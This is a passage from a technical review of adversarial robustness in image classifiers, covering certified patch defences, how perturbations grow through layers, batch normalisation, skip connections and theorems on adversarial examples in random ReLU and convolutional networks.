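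These figures are doubtful as guarantees. The paper's theorems show that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that the voting rule then finds the right label. Suppose six copies hide the patch and get the label "cat". If a seventh copy, with the patch only partly hidden, also gets "cat", there may be no label that appears exactly six times. The defence then returns the majority label, which may be wrong. An attacker might also make a wrong label appear exactly six times.

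The reported figures are close to those achieved under a weaker guarantee. Minority Reports, an older defence, masks the image once and raises an alarm if the labels disagree, but does not try to recover the correct label. In the PatchCURE experiments, it certified 74.3% of ImageNet images with a ViT against a patch of the same size.

### Comparison at equal patch size

PatchCURE combines small receptive fields with masking. Its early layers have small fields, so a patch corrupts only part of their output. It then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to that output instead of to the image, and the later layers can have large fields. Moving the masking to a later layer saves time, because the early layers run only once.

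*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest comparison, testing its own masking defence alongside PatchCURE and VOT, a descendant of de-randomised smoothing that combines predictions from parts of the image. The table shows results for ImageNet with a single patch covering 2% of the image. The figures for PatchCleanser with a ResNet come from Lyu and colleagues.

| Defence | Main method | Clean | Certified |
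|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | Small fields | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | Small fields | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCURE, BagNet-17 | Small fields, masked features | 65.4% | 44.1% |
| PatchCURE, BagNet-33 | Small fields, masked features | 70.8% | 42.2% |
| VOT, 2026 test | Predictions from parts of the image | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE, 2026 test | Masked features | 81.4% | 53.4% |
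| MRCert | Masked image, up to four masks | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | Masked image | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT | Masked image | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask, ResNet | Masked image | 81.7% | 69.8% (guarantee doubtful) |

Even without CertMask, the best results come from masking the input of a network with large receptive fields. The networks and their training differ, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but extra training data explains little of PatchCleanser's lead. A ViT trained only on ImageNet's standard training set still certified 61.1%. BagNets also improved greatly when PatchCURE replaced robust masking with two-round masking and used newer training, which suggests that PatchGuard's low figures were not entirely due to its small receptive fields.

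Small receptive fields do have an advantage in speed. On the same graphics card, PatchCURE with BagNet-17 classified 115 images per second, compared with about two for the most robust version of PatchCleanser and 296 for an undefended ResNet.

MRCert has lower certified accuracy, but it can certify an image that already contains a successful patch. Earlier masking defences can only certify a clean image in advance, because hiding a successful patch changes the label, and their certificates require the predictions to agree. MRCert avoids this problem by applying up to four masks. It certified 35.1% of the ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier mislabelled after an actual attack with a 16-pixel patch, whereas PatchCURE certified none.

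### Whether large fields cause the vulnerability

PatchCleanser shows that a strong defence doesn't require small receptive fields. Its success is still compatible with large fields being harmful, because it hides the patch before classification and leaves the fragile classifier unchanged.

The proofs for BagNets don't show that large receptive fields are harmful either. They show that a patch can do only limited damage if it reaches few features and the aggregation rule limits the effect of each. When a patch can reach many features, the proofs no longer apply, but the changes to those features may still be harmless, as they were in one of Vargas and Su's failed one-pixel attacks.

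A direct test would use the same patch attack on an undefended BagNet and an undefended ResNet, both with ordinary averaging. PatchGuard's case study attacked only the ResNet. In the PatchCURE experiments, both kinds of network have a certified accuracy of 0% without a defence, but this shows only that robustness can't be proved with ordinary averaging. The CIFAR-10 comparison of three field sizes is closer to a direct test because it used the same aggregation rule for all three. But each BagNet learned its own weights, and certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

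There is also some evidence that training can make an ordinary network resist local changes. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to verify ReLU networks without relying on masks or small receptive fields. For an adversarially trained digit classifier, the method verified 91% of the test samples, compared with at most 70% for earlier verification methods. However, it assumes a weaker attacker than the other defences do, because it limits the ℓ2 norm of the change within the patch, while they allow any change there.

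### Small fields under dense perturbations

A dense perturbation can change all 676 features of BagNet-17, so the limit of 36 corrupted features no longer holds. Robust masking would delete 36 scores for each class and leave the other 640 under the attacker's influence. If the attacker lowers every local score for "cat" by 0.1 and raises every score for "dog" by 0.1, the gap between their averages shrinks by 0.2, and deleting a window does little to undo this. The certificate therefore does not cover dense attacks, although it does cover one-pixel attacks.

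Small receptive fields might still make a network more or less sensitive to dense perturbations, but the number of input pixels doesn't determine which. A BagNet averages local scores from across the image, so its class scores depend on nearly as many pixels as a ResNet's do. Sensitivity depends on the size of the derivatives, which the learned weights affect as well as the architecture. The margins could differ too, since small crops contain less evidence about the object.

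PatchGuard and PatchCURE tested only patch attacks, so their results do not answer this question. One way to investigate it would be to train BagNets with several receptive field sizes and a ResNet in the same way, then compare their robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

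## Growth and shrinkage of a perturbation from layer to layer

A change that is small in the first layer can still alter the answer if later layers enlarge it. To follow a change through the network, we can treat the network as a chain of L layers. For a small change, each layer behaves like a fixed set of weighted sums. The weights form the layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs at that point. The first layer turns a perturbation δ into J₁δ, the second turns that into J₂J₁δ, and the class scores change by approximately

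J_L × … × J₂ × J₁ × δ.

In a ReLU network, this is exact until the change switches a unit on or off. The Jacobian of ReLU is diagonal, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one.

### The product bound and why it is loose

The norm of a matrix, written ‖J‖, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. Applying this definition to one layer at a time gives

‖J₂J₁δ‖ ≤ ‖J₂‖ × ‖J₁δ‖ ≤ ‖J₂‖ × ‖J₁‖ × ‖δ‖,

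and so on for further layers. The same limit holds for large changes, because a straight line between two images consists of many small steps, each of which obeys it. Since ReLU contributes a factor of at most 1, the Lipschitz constant of a plain ReLU network is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices.

Each row of a convolutional layer's weight matrix contains the kernel's weights at one position and zeros elsewhere. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) shows how to compute the ℓ∞ norm of this matrix directly from the kernels, by summing the absolute weights for each output channel and taking the largest sum. A layer of the 576-input units with weights of ±1/24 has a norm of 24, so five such layers have a product bound of 24⁵, or about 8 million.

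The network's true Lipschitz constant is usually much smaller than the product of its layers' norms. A change reaches this bound only if it leaves each layer in the direction that the next layer enlarges most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both have a norm of 2, so ten alternating layers have a bound of 1,024, but together they return every change to its original size. In a more extreme case, two units both compute ReLU(1,000x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other and multiplies the result by 1,000. Both layers have large norms, but the output is always zero. Liang and Huang prove that the norms of all layers in a ReLU network can be arbitrarily large while its Lipschitz constant is 0.

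The bound also covers inputs that look nothing like an image. When an attacker can change an image only slightly, the *local* Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change. This constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change among inputs near that image.

### Five layers with gains of 2 and 0.5

Now suppose the layers do line up, with five identical linear layers that each double the first coordinate and halve the second. Together they multiply the first by 2⁵ = 32 and divide the second by 32.

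| | At the input | After five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation in the first direction | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Perturbation in the second direction | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Clean signal in the first direction | 1 | 32 |
| Clean signal in the second direction | 1 | 0.03 |

The growth of a perturbation matters only relative to the clean signal, and only in directions that affect the class scores. If the evidence for the right class lies in the first direction, a perturbation in that direction that starts at a tenth of the evidence is still a tenth of it after the five layers, so the 32-fold growth doesn't help the attacker. If the evidence lies in the second direction, the same perturbation goes from a tenth of the evidence to about 100 times as large as the evidence. It can then change the answer, provided the class scores depend on the first coordinate.

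Random noise rarely lines up with such a direction. Suppose perturbations to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, grow 32-fold in one direction and shrink 32-fold in all the others. A random perturbation of length 0.1 typically has only about 1/55 of its length in the growing direction, so it shrinks to about 0.06, while a perturbation aimed in that direction grows to 3.2. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) calls a classifier "probabilistically stable" when destabilising changes exist near an image but random noise is extremely unlikely to produce one. Measurements of growth in real networks are therefore most informative when they compare an adversarial perturbation with a random one.

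### Relative growth in an Inception network

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, compared clean and altered images layer by layer in Inception v3, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In each layer, they summed the absolute differences between the values for a clean image and those for an altered one, then divided by the sum of the absolute values for the clean image. A result of 0.5 means the difference is half as large as the clean signal.

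Liao and colleagues averaged the results over 30 images, altered by up to 16 steps on the 256-level scale. In the top layer, the relative difference was much larger for adversarial images than for images with Gaussian noise. It was almost as large when the adversarial images had first gone through a denoiser, a network trained to restore the original pixels. The denoiser removed much of the perturbation, but the rest grew from layer to layer. They named this the "error amplification effect".

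Some of this growth results from how they chose the images, because a successful attack must by definition change the class scores substantially. The denoiser results are more informative because they separate the size of a perturbation from its effect. On a larger test set with the same limit, the denoiser cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. A cruder denoiser left a larger error of 0.0360 but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

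The researchers then trained the better denoiser to restore the network's class scores instead of the pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, although the denoised images differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images did. In the top layer, their difference from the originals was nearly as small as that caused by random noise. A larger change to the pixels thus produced a smaller change in the scores, which is hard to explain unless a perturbation's growth depends mainly on its direction. The 69.2% doesn't establish robustness, however, because the attacks targeted the classifier without its denoiser, while an adaptive attack would target both together.

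### Five networks and two kinds of distance

A study of five other networks found a different pattern. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, compared clean and adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs at several depths. They used two measures:

- **Normalised Euclidean distance** is the length of the difference between the two sets of values, adjusted for the number of values in the layer.
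- **Cosine distance** is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

The Euclidean distance stayed small throughout the convolutional layers and then jumped at the last layer, which computes the class scores. The cosine distance rose gradually in three networks and fluctuated in two. At the last layer, the cosine distance fell to nearly zero in every network except a 50-layer ResNet.

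Much of this pattern, which seems to contradict progressive growth, could come from how distance was measured. If Yoon and colleagues divided each distance by the number of values, as their description suggests, they overcorrected for layer size. When every value changes by the same amount, the Euclidean distance grows only with the square root of the number of values. After this division, a change of 0.1 in every value would look 36 times as large in 200 class scores as in a 64×64 grid with 64 channels. Layer size matters less at the final step, where a 50-layer ResNet goes from 2,048 averaged features to the class scores. The researchers suggest that the jump there happens because training makes networks overconfident, which pushes the scores far apart.

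A cosine distance near zero doesn't guarantee that the prediction is unchanged either. If a network gives "cat" a score of 10 and "dog" a 9 for the clean image, then "cat" a 9 and "dog" a 10 for the altered one, the cosine distance between the two outputs is only 0.006, but the prediction has changed from "cat" to "dog".

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the type of final layer causes the jump. In a 201-layer network, replacing the last layer with a convolution made little difference. Adding a softened form of ReLU after the last layer reduced the Euclidean distance and increased the cosine distance, but accuracy on the most heavily perturbed images fell only from 32.0% to 30.7%. The size of the jump therefore doesn't explain the errors. The study had no random-noise baseline, and the attacks targeted a separate, smaller ResNet, so it can't show how much of the change was specific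 to perturbations that fool the network being measured.

### Layer size and activation scale

A small LeNet shows how far the choice of measure can affect the result. Hou and colleagues attacked this network on MNIST digits with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and recorded the differences between clean and attacked images in each layer. These are their figures for the ordinary version, built from weighted sums:

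| | Largest difference | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 0.30 | 93.21 |
| Layer 1 | 1.56 | 271.20 |
| Layer 2 | 1.89 | 79.52 |
| Layer 3 | 2.32 | 18.77 |
| Output | 3.34 | 9.84 |

The largest difference grows elevenfold between input and output, while the sum first triples and then falls to about a tenth of its original value. The two measures disagree mostly because the output has far fewer values to add up. A sum of 93.21 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit is an average change of 0.12 per pixel, while a sum of 9.84 over the ten class scores is an average change of 0.98 per score.

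Correcting for the number of values doesn't correct for their scale. In a ReLU network, we can multiply all the weights and biases of one layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any class score. This makes every difference in the first of these layers ten times larger but leaves the network exactly as vulnerable. Absolute differences in a hidden layer are therefore partly arbitrary. Dividing by the clean signal, as Liao and colleagues did, removes this problem. Hou and colleagues' figures don't include the size of the clean values, so we can't tell whether 3.34 is large compared with the margin. The same is true of their version with least-absolute-deviation layers, where the largest difference at the output was only 0.57.

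Scale also varies from image to image within one network. *The Role of Feature Vector Scale in the Adversarial Vulnerability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) grouped CIFAR-10 images by the length of their feature vectors, the values from which the network computes the class scores. Images with short vectors had higher error rates under attack, and the attack turned their vectors by larger angles. A sideways change of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a vector of length 2 by about 27 degrees. These results fit the idea that the clean signal matters as much as the perturbation, although images with short vectors may be harder to classify for other reasons.

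### Interventions on early channels

Layerwise differences show where a perturbation is large, but not which part of it causes the error. Coppola and Lee tested this more directly by replacing first-layer channels in a CIFAR-10 network with their adversarial versions. Replacing three of the 16 channels was enough to break the network, but replacing a single channel lowered accuracy by up to 19%, so the damage depended heavily on channels acting together.

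The damage was more concentrated for some tasks than for others. In a larger network for Imagenette, certain sets of four channels out of 32 cut accuracy by more than 50%. In a small network that only distinguished 3s from 7s, serious damage required almost half the channels.

The number of channels needed also varied with the attack. The three-channel result came from a self-tuning version of PGD. When Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs, they had to swap nearly all the channels to cause comparable damage. Yet the channels with the greatest effect on the class scores were largely the same for all three attacks. The network evidently has some particularly sensitive channels, but an attack can succeed without concentrating its effect in them.

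These experiments identify the channels through which a perturbation causes harm, but not the layers that amplify it. A swapped channel still passes through the rest of the network, where a change that was harmless in the first layer may become harmful.

### Attributing vulnerability to layers

*Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared layers by training only some of them adversarially. It found that all layers of an adversarially trained network contribute to its robustness, but the earlier ones contribute more. Tracking perturbations through the layers supported the same conclusion. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) measured the robustness of individual features and found that ordinary and adversarially trained networks already differed in the second layer. The gap was wider in higher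 layers, which the paper describes as a possible bottleneck. The two findings are compatible because a fault that begins in an early layer can become more obvious in later ones.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao's *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* examines how much robustness a layer's output still makes possible. It treats the first few layers as a *feature extractor* and tests whether small perturbations can make two images produce identical features. If an attacker can do this to images of a cat and a dog, no later layer can classify both perturbed images correctly.

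The test misses layers that make features fragile without making them identical. A later layer could exactly undo the five layers with gains of 2 and 0.5 by dividing the first coordinate by 32 and multiplying the second by 32, so two different inputs never give the same output. The five layers therefore count as harmless under the test, even if all the evidence lies in the direction that shrinks. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out that this makes the test uninformative for most convolutional layers. Sixteen channels on a 32×32 grid, for example, hold 16,384 values, more than five times as many as the image, so the layer need not lose any information. Only layers that reduce the number of values appear harmful under the test.

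Their solution is to pass each layer's output through a random linear projection, which compresses it to fewer numbers, and then look for perturbations that make the compressed outputs match. For example, suppose we compress the two coordinates to their sum, and take a cat and a dog that differ only by 1 in the second direction. At the input, an attacker has to move the two images towards each other by a total of 0.71 to make their sums equal. After the five layers, about 0.001 is enough. For two images that differ only by 1 in the first direction, the required movement rises from 0.71 to about 1. The method therefore distinguishes harmful growth from harmless growth. But a real network's later layers are trained, not random, and may use or ignore quite different directions from those that a random projection preserves.

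### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain layers that explicitly rescale their values. *Batch normalisation* subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another learned number. During training, the network calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images. After training, it uses fixed estimates of both, so the layer multiplies any change in a channel's values by γ/σ.

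Normalisation with γ = 1 and σ = 0.1 makes a change ten times larger, but it enlarges the clean variation in that channel equally. The danger comes when the network treats channels alike even though their clean variation differs. Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.01, and an attacker moves both by 0.02. After normalisation with γ = 1, the first has moved by 0.02 and the second by 2, which is twice its standard deviation. If the next layer gives the two channels similar weights, the attacker can exploit the second, which hardly varies in real images. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers failed in a similar way when rescaling each pixel before training tilted the decision boundary.

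Batch normalisation also makes the size of the preceding kernel's weights almost irrelevant. Doubling all the weights doubles σ, so the normalised output stays the same. This complicates Coppola and Lee's finding that channels with larger kernels tend to be more vulnerable. ResNets ordinarily normalise each channel right after the convolution, which would cancel the effect of kernel size. Large weights could still matter in a channel that varies little on clean images, because σ would then be small and would cancel less of their effect.

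The case against normalisation rests mainly on *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019). On five standard datasets, they found that batch normalisation reduced robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise by double-digit percentages. When they replaced it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, vulnerability no longer depended on the number of input values. Their results agree with an earlier theoretical analysis in which batch normalisation made gradients explode. However, replacing normalisation with weight decay changes two things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how normalisation alone affects the link between vulnerability and input size.

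*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the weakness of batch normalisation to its estimated means and standard deviations. Adversarial images have different statistics from clean ones, so estimates based on one kind may not suit the other. The paper cites another team's excellent results from training with separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. This suggests that mixing the two kinds causes at least part of the problem, although those results concerned accuracy on a range of classification datasets, not robustness alone. Adversarially trained ResNets generally keep their normalisation layers, so networks with normalisation can still be robust. The evidence suggests that normalisation often makes ordinarily trained networks less robust, but that it isn't a necessary cause of vulnerability.

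### Skip connections

A skip connection around a block with Jacobian J changes the Jacobian to I + J. The identity matrix I carries a perturbation past the block unchanged, so the perturbation shrinks only if the change it causes in the block's output partly cancels it.

If each of ten blocks shrinks every change to half its size or less, the chain without skip connections reduces every change to less than a thousandth of its original size. With skip connections, each step multiplies a change by between 0.5 and 1.5, so the chain could enlarge it by a factor of up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But the clean signal uses the same connections and would also almost disappear without them, so skip connections help perturbations survive without favouring them over the signal.

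Liang and Huang trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of only 1/255. VGG-11, which has no skip connections, kept 60.2% accuracy, while the three networks with skip connections kept between 34.8% and 37.0%. On clean images, VGG-11 was slightly less accurate, at 90.4% against 91.8% to 93.2%. The networks also differed in depth, width and block design, so skip connections may not be the reason for the gap under attack. In Yoon and colleagues' study, the 50-layer ResNet showed less Euclidean growth at the last layer than VGG-19, but its class scores changed direction more than those of any other network tested.

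### Robust networks with large layer norms

Several defences try to reduce layer norms, based on the assumption that large norms make a network vulnerable. Liang and Huang object that this assumption holds only if large layer norms produce a large Lipschitz constant, which must in turn produce changes near real images that are steep enough to change the network's answer. Large layer norms may not produce a large Lipschitz constant, because the effects of different layers can cancel. Even a network with a large constant may be steep only where there are no real images.

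A network can be robust even if its Lipschitz constant is large. Suppose that all cats lie at 0 on a line and all dogs at 1, and the attacker can move an image by at most 0.1. A classifier can be flat up to 0.45, rise steeply between 0.45 and 0.55, and be flat again after that. No permitted perturbation reaches the rise, however steep it is. Liang and Huang prove more generally that if images of different classes are always more than twice the perturbation limit apart, some neural network has perfect robust accuracy and a Lipschitz constant as large as we like. Their theorem does not show whether training will find such a network.

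They also tested the assumption by penalising or capping layer norms during ordinary training. At limits of 4/255 and 8/255, robust accuracy was essentially zero whatever they did, so they compared the networks at 1/255. The results for an 18-layer ResNet were mixed:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No norm control | 93.2% | 37.0% |
| Strongest weight decay | 94.3% | 28.2% |
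| Strongest penalty on ℓ∞ layer norms | 93.0% | 20.0% |
| ℓ2 layer norms capped at 0.5 | 93.6% | 35.2% |
| ℓ2 layer norms capped at 1.5 | 94.2% | 43.2% |

The strongest penalties on layer norms made the network less robust, while a moderate cap raised its robust accuracy by about six points. But the same cap lowered the robust accuracy of VGG-11 from 60.2% to 54.1%. Reducing layer norms therefore has no consistent effect on robustness.

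In a further experiment, Liang and Huang trained the four networks with three kinds of adversarial training. The resulting layer norms were similar to those of the ordinary networks or larger, and they were especially large in the ResNet and in a related network, SENet. This is good evidence against using kernel norms to measure vulnerability, but weaker evidence about how much the layers amplify perturbations. Where batch normalisation follows a convolution, it cancels the kernel's scale, so the kernel's norm is a poor guide to the layer's gain. A robust network could therefore have larger kernels and still enlarge perturbations less.

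Strict control of the Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee much practical robustness either. Liang and Huang tested a published network whose layers can't increase the ℓ2 length of a change. It classified 72.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 8.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks at the time. This is consistent with the margin formula. An attack at 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, only images with a margin above about 2.46 are certain to be safe. Such margins are hard to achieve in a network that can't enlarge the differences between images.

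A narrower form of the amplification account still holds. A small perturbation succeeds when the layers, acting on inputs near a particular image, enlarge it enough in the right direction to overcome the margin. Depth can make this easy, because a perturbation that grows by 50% per layer relative to the clean signal is about 58 times larger, relative to that signal, after ten layers. But depth compounds shrinkage in the same way. Normalisation and skip connections change how strongly signals pass through the network, while the weights largely determine whether the perturbation grows faster than the clean signal.

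## Adversarial examples in untrained random networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so any fragility must come from its architecture and its *initialisation*, the rule for drawing the random weights. Their effects are not fully separable, because an architecture needs weights to compute anything.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, contrast this approach with proofs that any classifier must have adversarial examples when the images are spread out. People classify photographs without being fooled in this way, so a robust classifier evidently exists, and the more interesting question is why networks differ from it.

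### Why the gradient grows with the number of pixels

A small ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change an output by at most about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute derivatives). In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) calculated how this norm depends on the number of input values, d, when the weights are random.

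The simplest case is a single unit connected to every input value. Standard initialisation makes the variance of the weights inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, and the absolute values of all d weights add up to about

d × 1/√d = √d.

The 576-input unit follows this rule, since its absolute weights add up to 24, the square root of 576. The average absolute weight m in Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, εmn, therefore shrinks as the number of inputs n grows, and the change in the unit's output grows only with the square root of n. With ε = 0.01, the change is about 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.9 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

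In a deep ReLU network, the derivative of a class score with respect to one input value is a sum over all the paths from that input to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if it passes through an inactive unit. The weights are random with a mean of zero, so the products from different paths are uncorrelated, and the expected square of the sum is the sum of the expected squares. The usual initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs. About half the units are inactive, which cancels the 2. Each path therefore adds 1 divided by the product of the numbers of inputs along it to the expected squared derivative.

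Suppose a fully connected network has hidden layers of 100 and 50 units. Each input value has 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths to a class score, and each path adds 1/(d × 100 × 50). The hidden layer sizes cancel, so the total is 1/d. A typical derivative is therefore again 1/√d, and the ℓ1 norm is again about √d.

For convolutional networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a random walk that starts at a class score and moves backwards, choosing among each unit's inputs with equal probability. The probability of following a path equals the amount that path adds to the expected square. Every walk ends at some input value, so these probabilities add to 1. If all input values have equivalent connections, each has an expected square of 1/d.

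The scaling therefore doesn't depend on the network's topology. Depth, kernel size, stride and number of channels change the individual paths but not their combined contribution to the gradient norm, so a stack of 3×3 convolutions and a fully connected network both have an ℓ1 gradient norm of order √d. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small kernels or growing receptive fields make networks vulnerable to dense perturbations, at least before training.

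The result has some exceptions. Padding makes the connections slightly unequal near the border, and the theorem doesn't cover skip connections. Average pooling reduces the gradient because it multiplies each of its a inputs by a fixed 1/a, whereas a random weight would typically be about 1/√a. Trained CIFAR-10 networks with average pooling were more robust than those with strided convolutions or max-pooling, at nearly the same accuracy, but the improvement was smaller than the theory predicted.

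### Trained networks at four image sizes

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the scaling holds after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256, copying adjacent pixels. They trained convolutional networks at each size, with the same number of parameters and with kernels spaced out to cover similar parts of the image. Their attack, a version of PGD, could change each pixel value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range.

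The average ℓ1 gradient norm on test images grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. From the smallest images to the largest, d increases 64-fold and √d eightfold. Clean accuracy was the same at every size. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it. Accuracy hardly fell until the dependence had nearly gone. The pattern was similar for real photographs in 12 classes, shrunk from 256 pixels a side.

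Copying pixels adds no information, so the task doesn't require the gradient to grow. If a network first averaged each block of identical pixels, its gradient would have the same ℓ1 norm at every image size. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers came close to this, tolerating the same change per pixel in small and enlarged digits. Ordinary training didn't produce such a solution in the convolutional networks, though adversarial training came close.

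As training went on, the gradient norm on the training images fell and became the same for all four sizes, even without adversarial training. On the test images, it rose and kept its √d scaling. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the kind of gradient they had at initialisation.

Part of this gap may also come from what the researchers measured. They used the gradient of the training loss, which shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1, however steeply its class scores change with the input. That probability is usually higher for images the network has trained on. This doesn't explain why the test gradients grow with √d, though, so the initialisation may well have a lasting effect.

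### Why random outputs have small margins

A large gradient makes a network vulnerable only if it is large relative to the margin. Theorems on random networks use networks with a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. The absolute value of that output serves as the margin, so the theorems compare the gradient with it.

In a random weighted sum of d input values that are each about 1 in size, the input vector has a length of about √d, and the weight vector has a length of about 1. A random direction in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given input, so most of the terms cancel and the output is only about 1, compared with about √d if the weights pointed in the same direction as the input. Moving the input a distance of 1 against the weights changes the output by 1, so a step of about that length flips the sign. For an input with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, that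 step is about 1/55 of the input's length.

The perturbation keeps its length through the network because it lines up with the weights, while the input's contribution shrinks from 55 to 1, so the perturbation doesn't have to grow.

### Theorems for fully connected networks

Daniely and Schacham extended this argument to random ReLU networks with several fully connected layers, each much narrower than the one before. They proved that most inputs x have an adversarial example within about ‖x‖/√d of x, up to logarithmic factors. An attacker can find this example by following the gradient in very small steps.

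The researchers also ran a small experiment on trained networks with two to eight layers, which distinguished even from odd MNIST digits. They rescaled each image to a length of 28 so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. Gradient descent found adversarial examples a few units away for most of the 1,000 images sampled, so the theory for random networks gave roughly the right scale.

Later work removed most of the restrictions on width. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one large gradient step is enough to fool random two-layer networks, including those with many more hidden units than inputs. They see this as theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation, because the step works only if the gradient stays nearly constant during it. For ReLU, they note that a single direction, fixed in advance,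 would also work for different inputs, so random networks can have "universal" perturbations, as trained networks were already known to.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also proved that the result fails for extremely deep networks. If the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random ReLU network computes almost the same output for every input, so no nearby input gives an output of the opposite sign.

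*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed a wide range of activation functions. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the direction of the attack, not in every direction around the input.

### Existence in random convolutional networks

Convolution complicates these proofs because it reuses the same random weights at every position, so the entries of a layer's matrix are no longer independent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) overcomes this difficulty with a geometric argument.

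At each position, the input is a list of channel values. Applying the same rotation to every list has the same statistical effect as drawing new weights, because Gaussian weights are equally likely to point in any direction. We can therefore treat the input as a random choice from all its rotated versions.

Suppose the network's output is positive for a reasonable share of these versions and negative for another reasonable share. By an isoperimetric inequality, a set that fills a reasonable share of a high-dimensional space of rotations comes close to almost every point in that space. Almost every version, including the original input, is therefore close to one whose output has the opposite sign.

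If the activation functions satisfy σ(−x) = −σ(x), negating the input negates the output, so each sign occurs in half the versions. The theorem then holds for a random convolutional first layer followed by any layered network with such activations. For ReLU, Daniely proves separately that both signs occur often enough if the depth is fixed and every layer has enough channels.

The proof doesn't show how to find the perturbation, and the distance isn't the shortest possible. For an input with 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, ignoring constant factors, the guaranteed distance is 1/8 of the input's length in the worst case and 1/64 for a typical input. The scaling for fully connected networks would give 1/256, because the input has 65,536 values.

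### One gradient step in a convolutional network

Daniely and Mehalel closed this gap for smooth activation functions. They proved that for any fixed input with values between -1 and 1, a single gradient step flips the sign of the output with a probability of at least 95% over the random weights. The length of this step has a limit that doesn't grow with the number of input values, N. If most of these values aren't close to zero, the input's length ‖x‖ is of order √N, so the perturbation is of order ‖x‖/√N. This matches the fully connected results, and for a random weighted sum no substantially shorter perturbation would usually work.

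The proof establishes three properties, each with high probability:

1. **The output is small.** Its size is at most some constant a.
2. **The gradient is not small.** Its length at the input is at least some constant C.
3. **The gradient changes little nearby.** Within a distance of 2a/C, it changes by at most C/3.

Suppose a = 1 and C = 0.5, and the output is 1. The attacker takes a step of length 4 against the gradient. The output falls by at least 0.5 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.33 per unit of distance, so it falls by at least 1.33 in total and ends at −0.33 or below.

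The output is small because the final layer is a random weighted sum whose terms mostly cancel. The gradient is not small, because each layer passes on a fixed share of a typical change in its input. This relies on the assumption that the activation function is never nearly flat at both r and −r. Gaussian weights make a unit's input equally likely to be r or −r, so the unit has at least an even chance of passing the change on.

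It is harder to show that the gradient changes little. A step changes the slopes of the activation functions throughout the network, and these changes could add up. But as the grid grows, the gradient spreads over more units and its largest entry shrinks towards zero, so a limited total change in the slopes has little effect. The total stays limited if the slopes vary smoothly and no layer stretches the perturbation too much, so the proof requires an upper bound on the stretching.

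### Splitting a convolution by frequency

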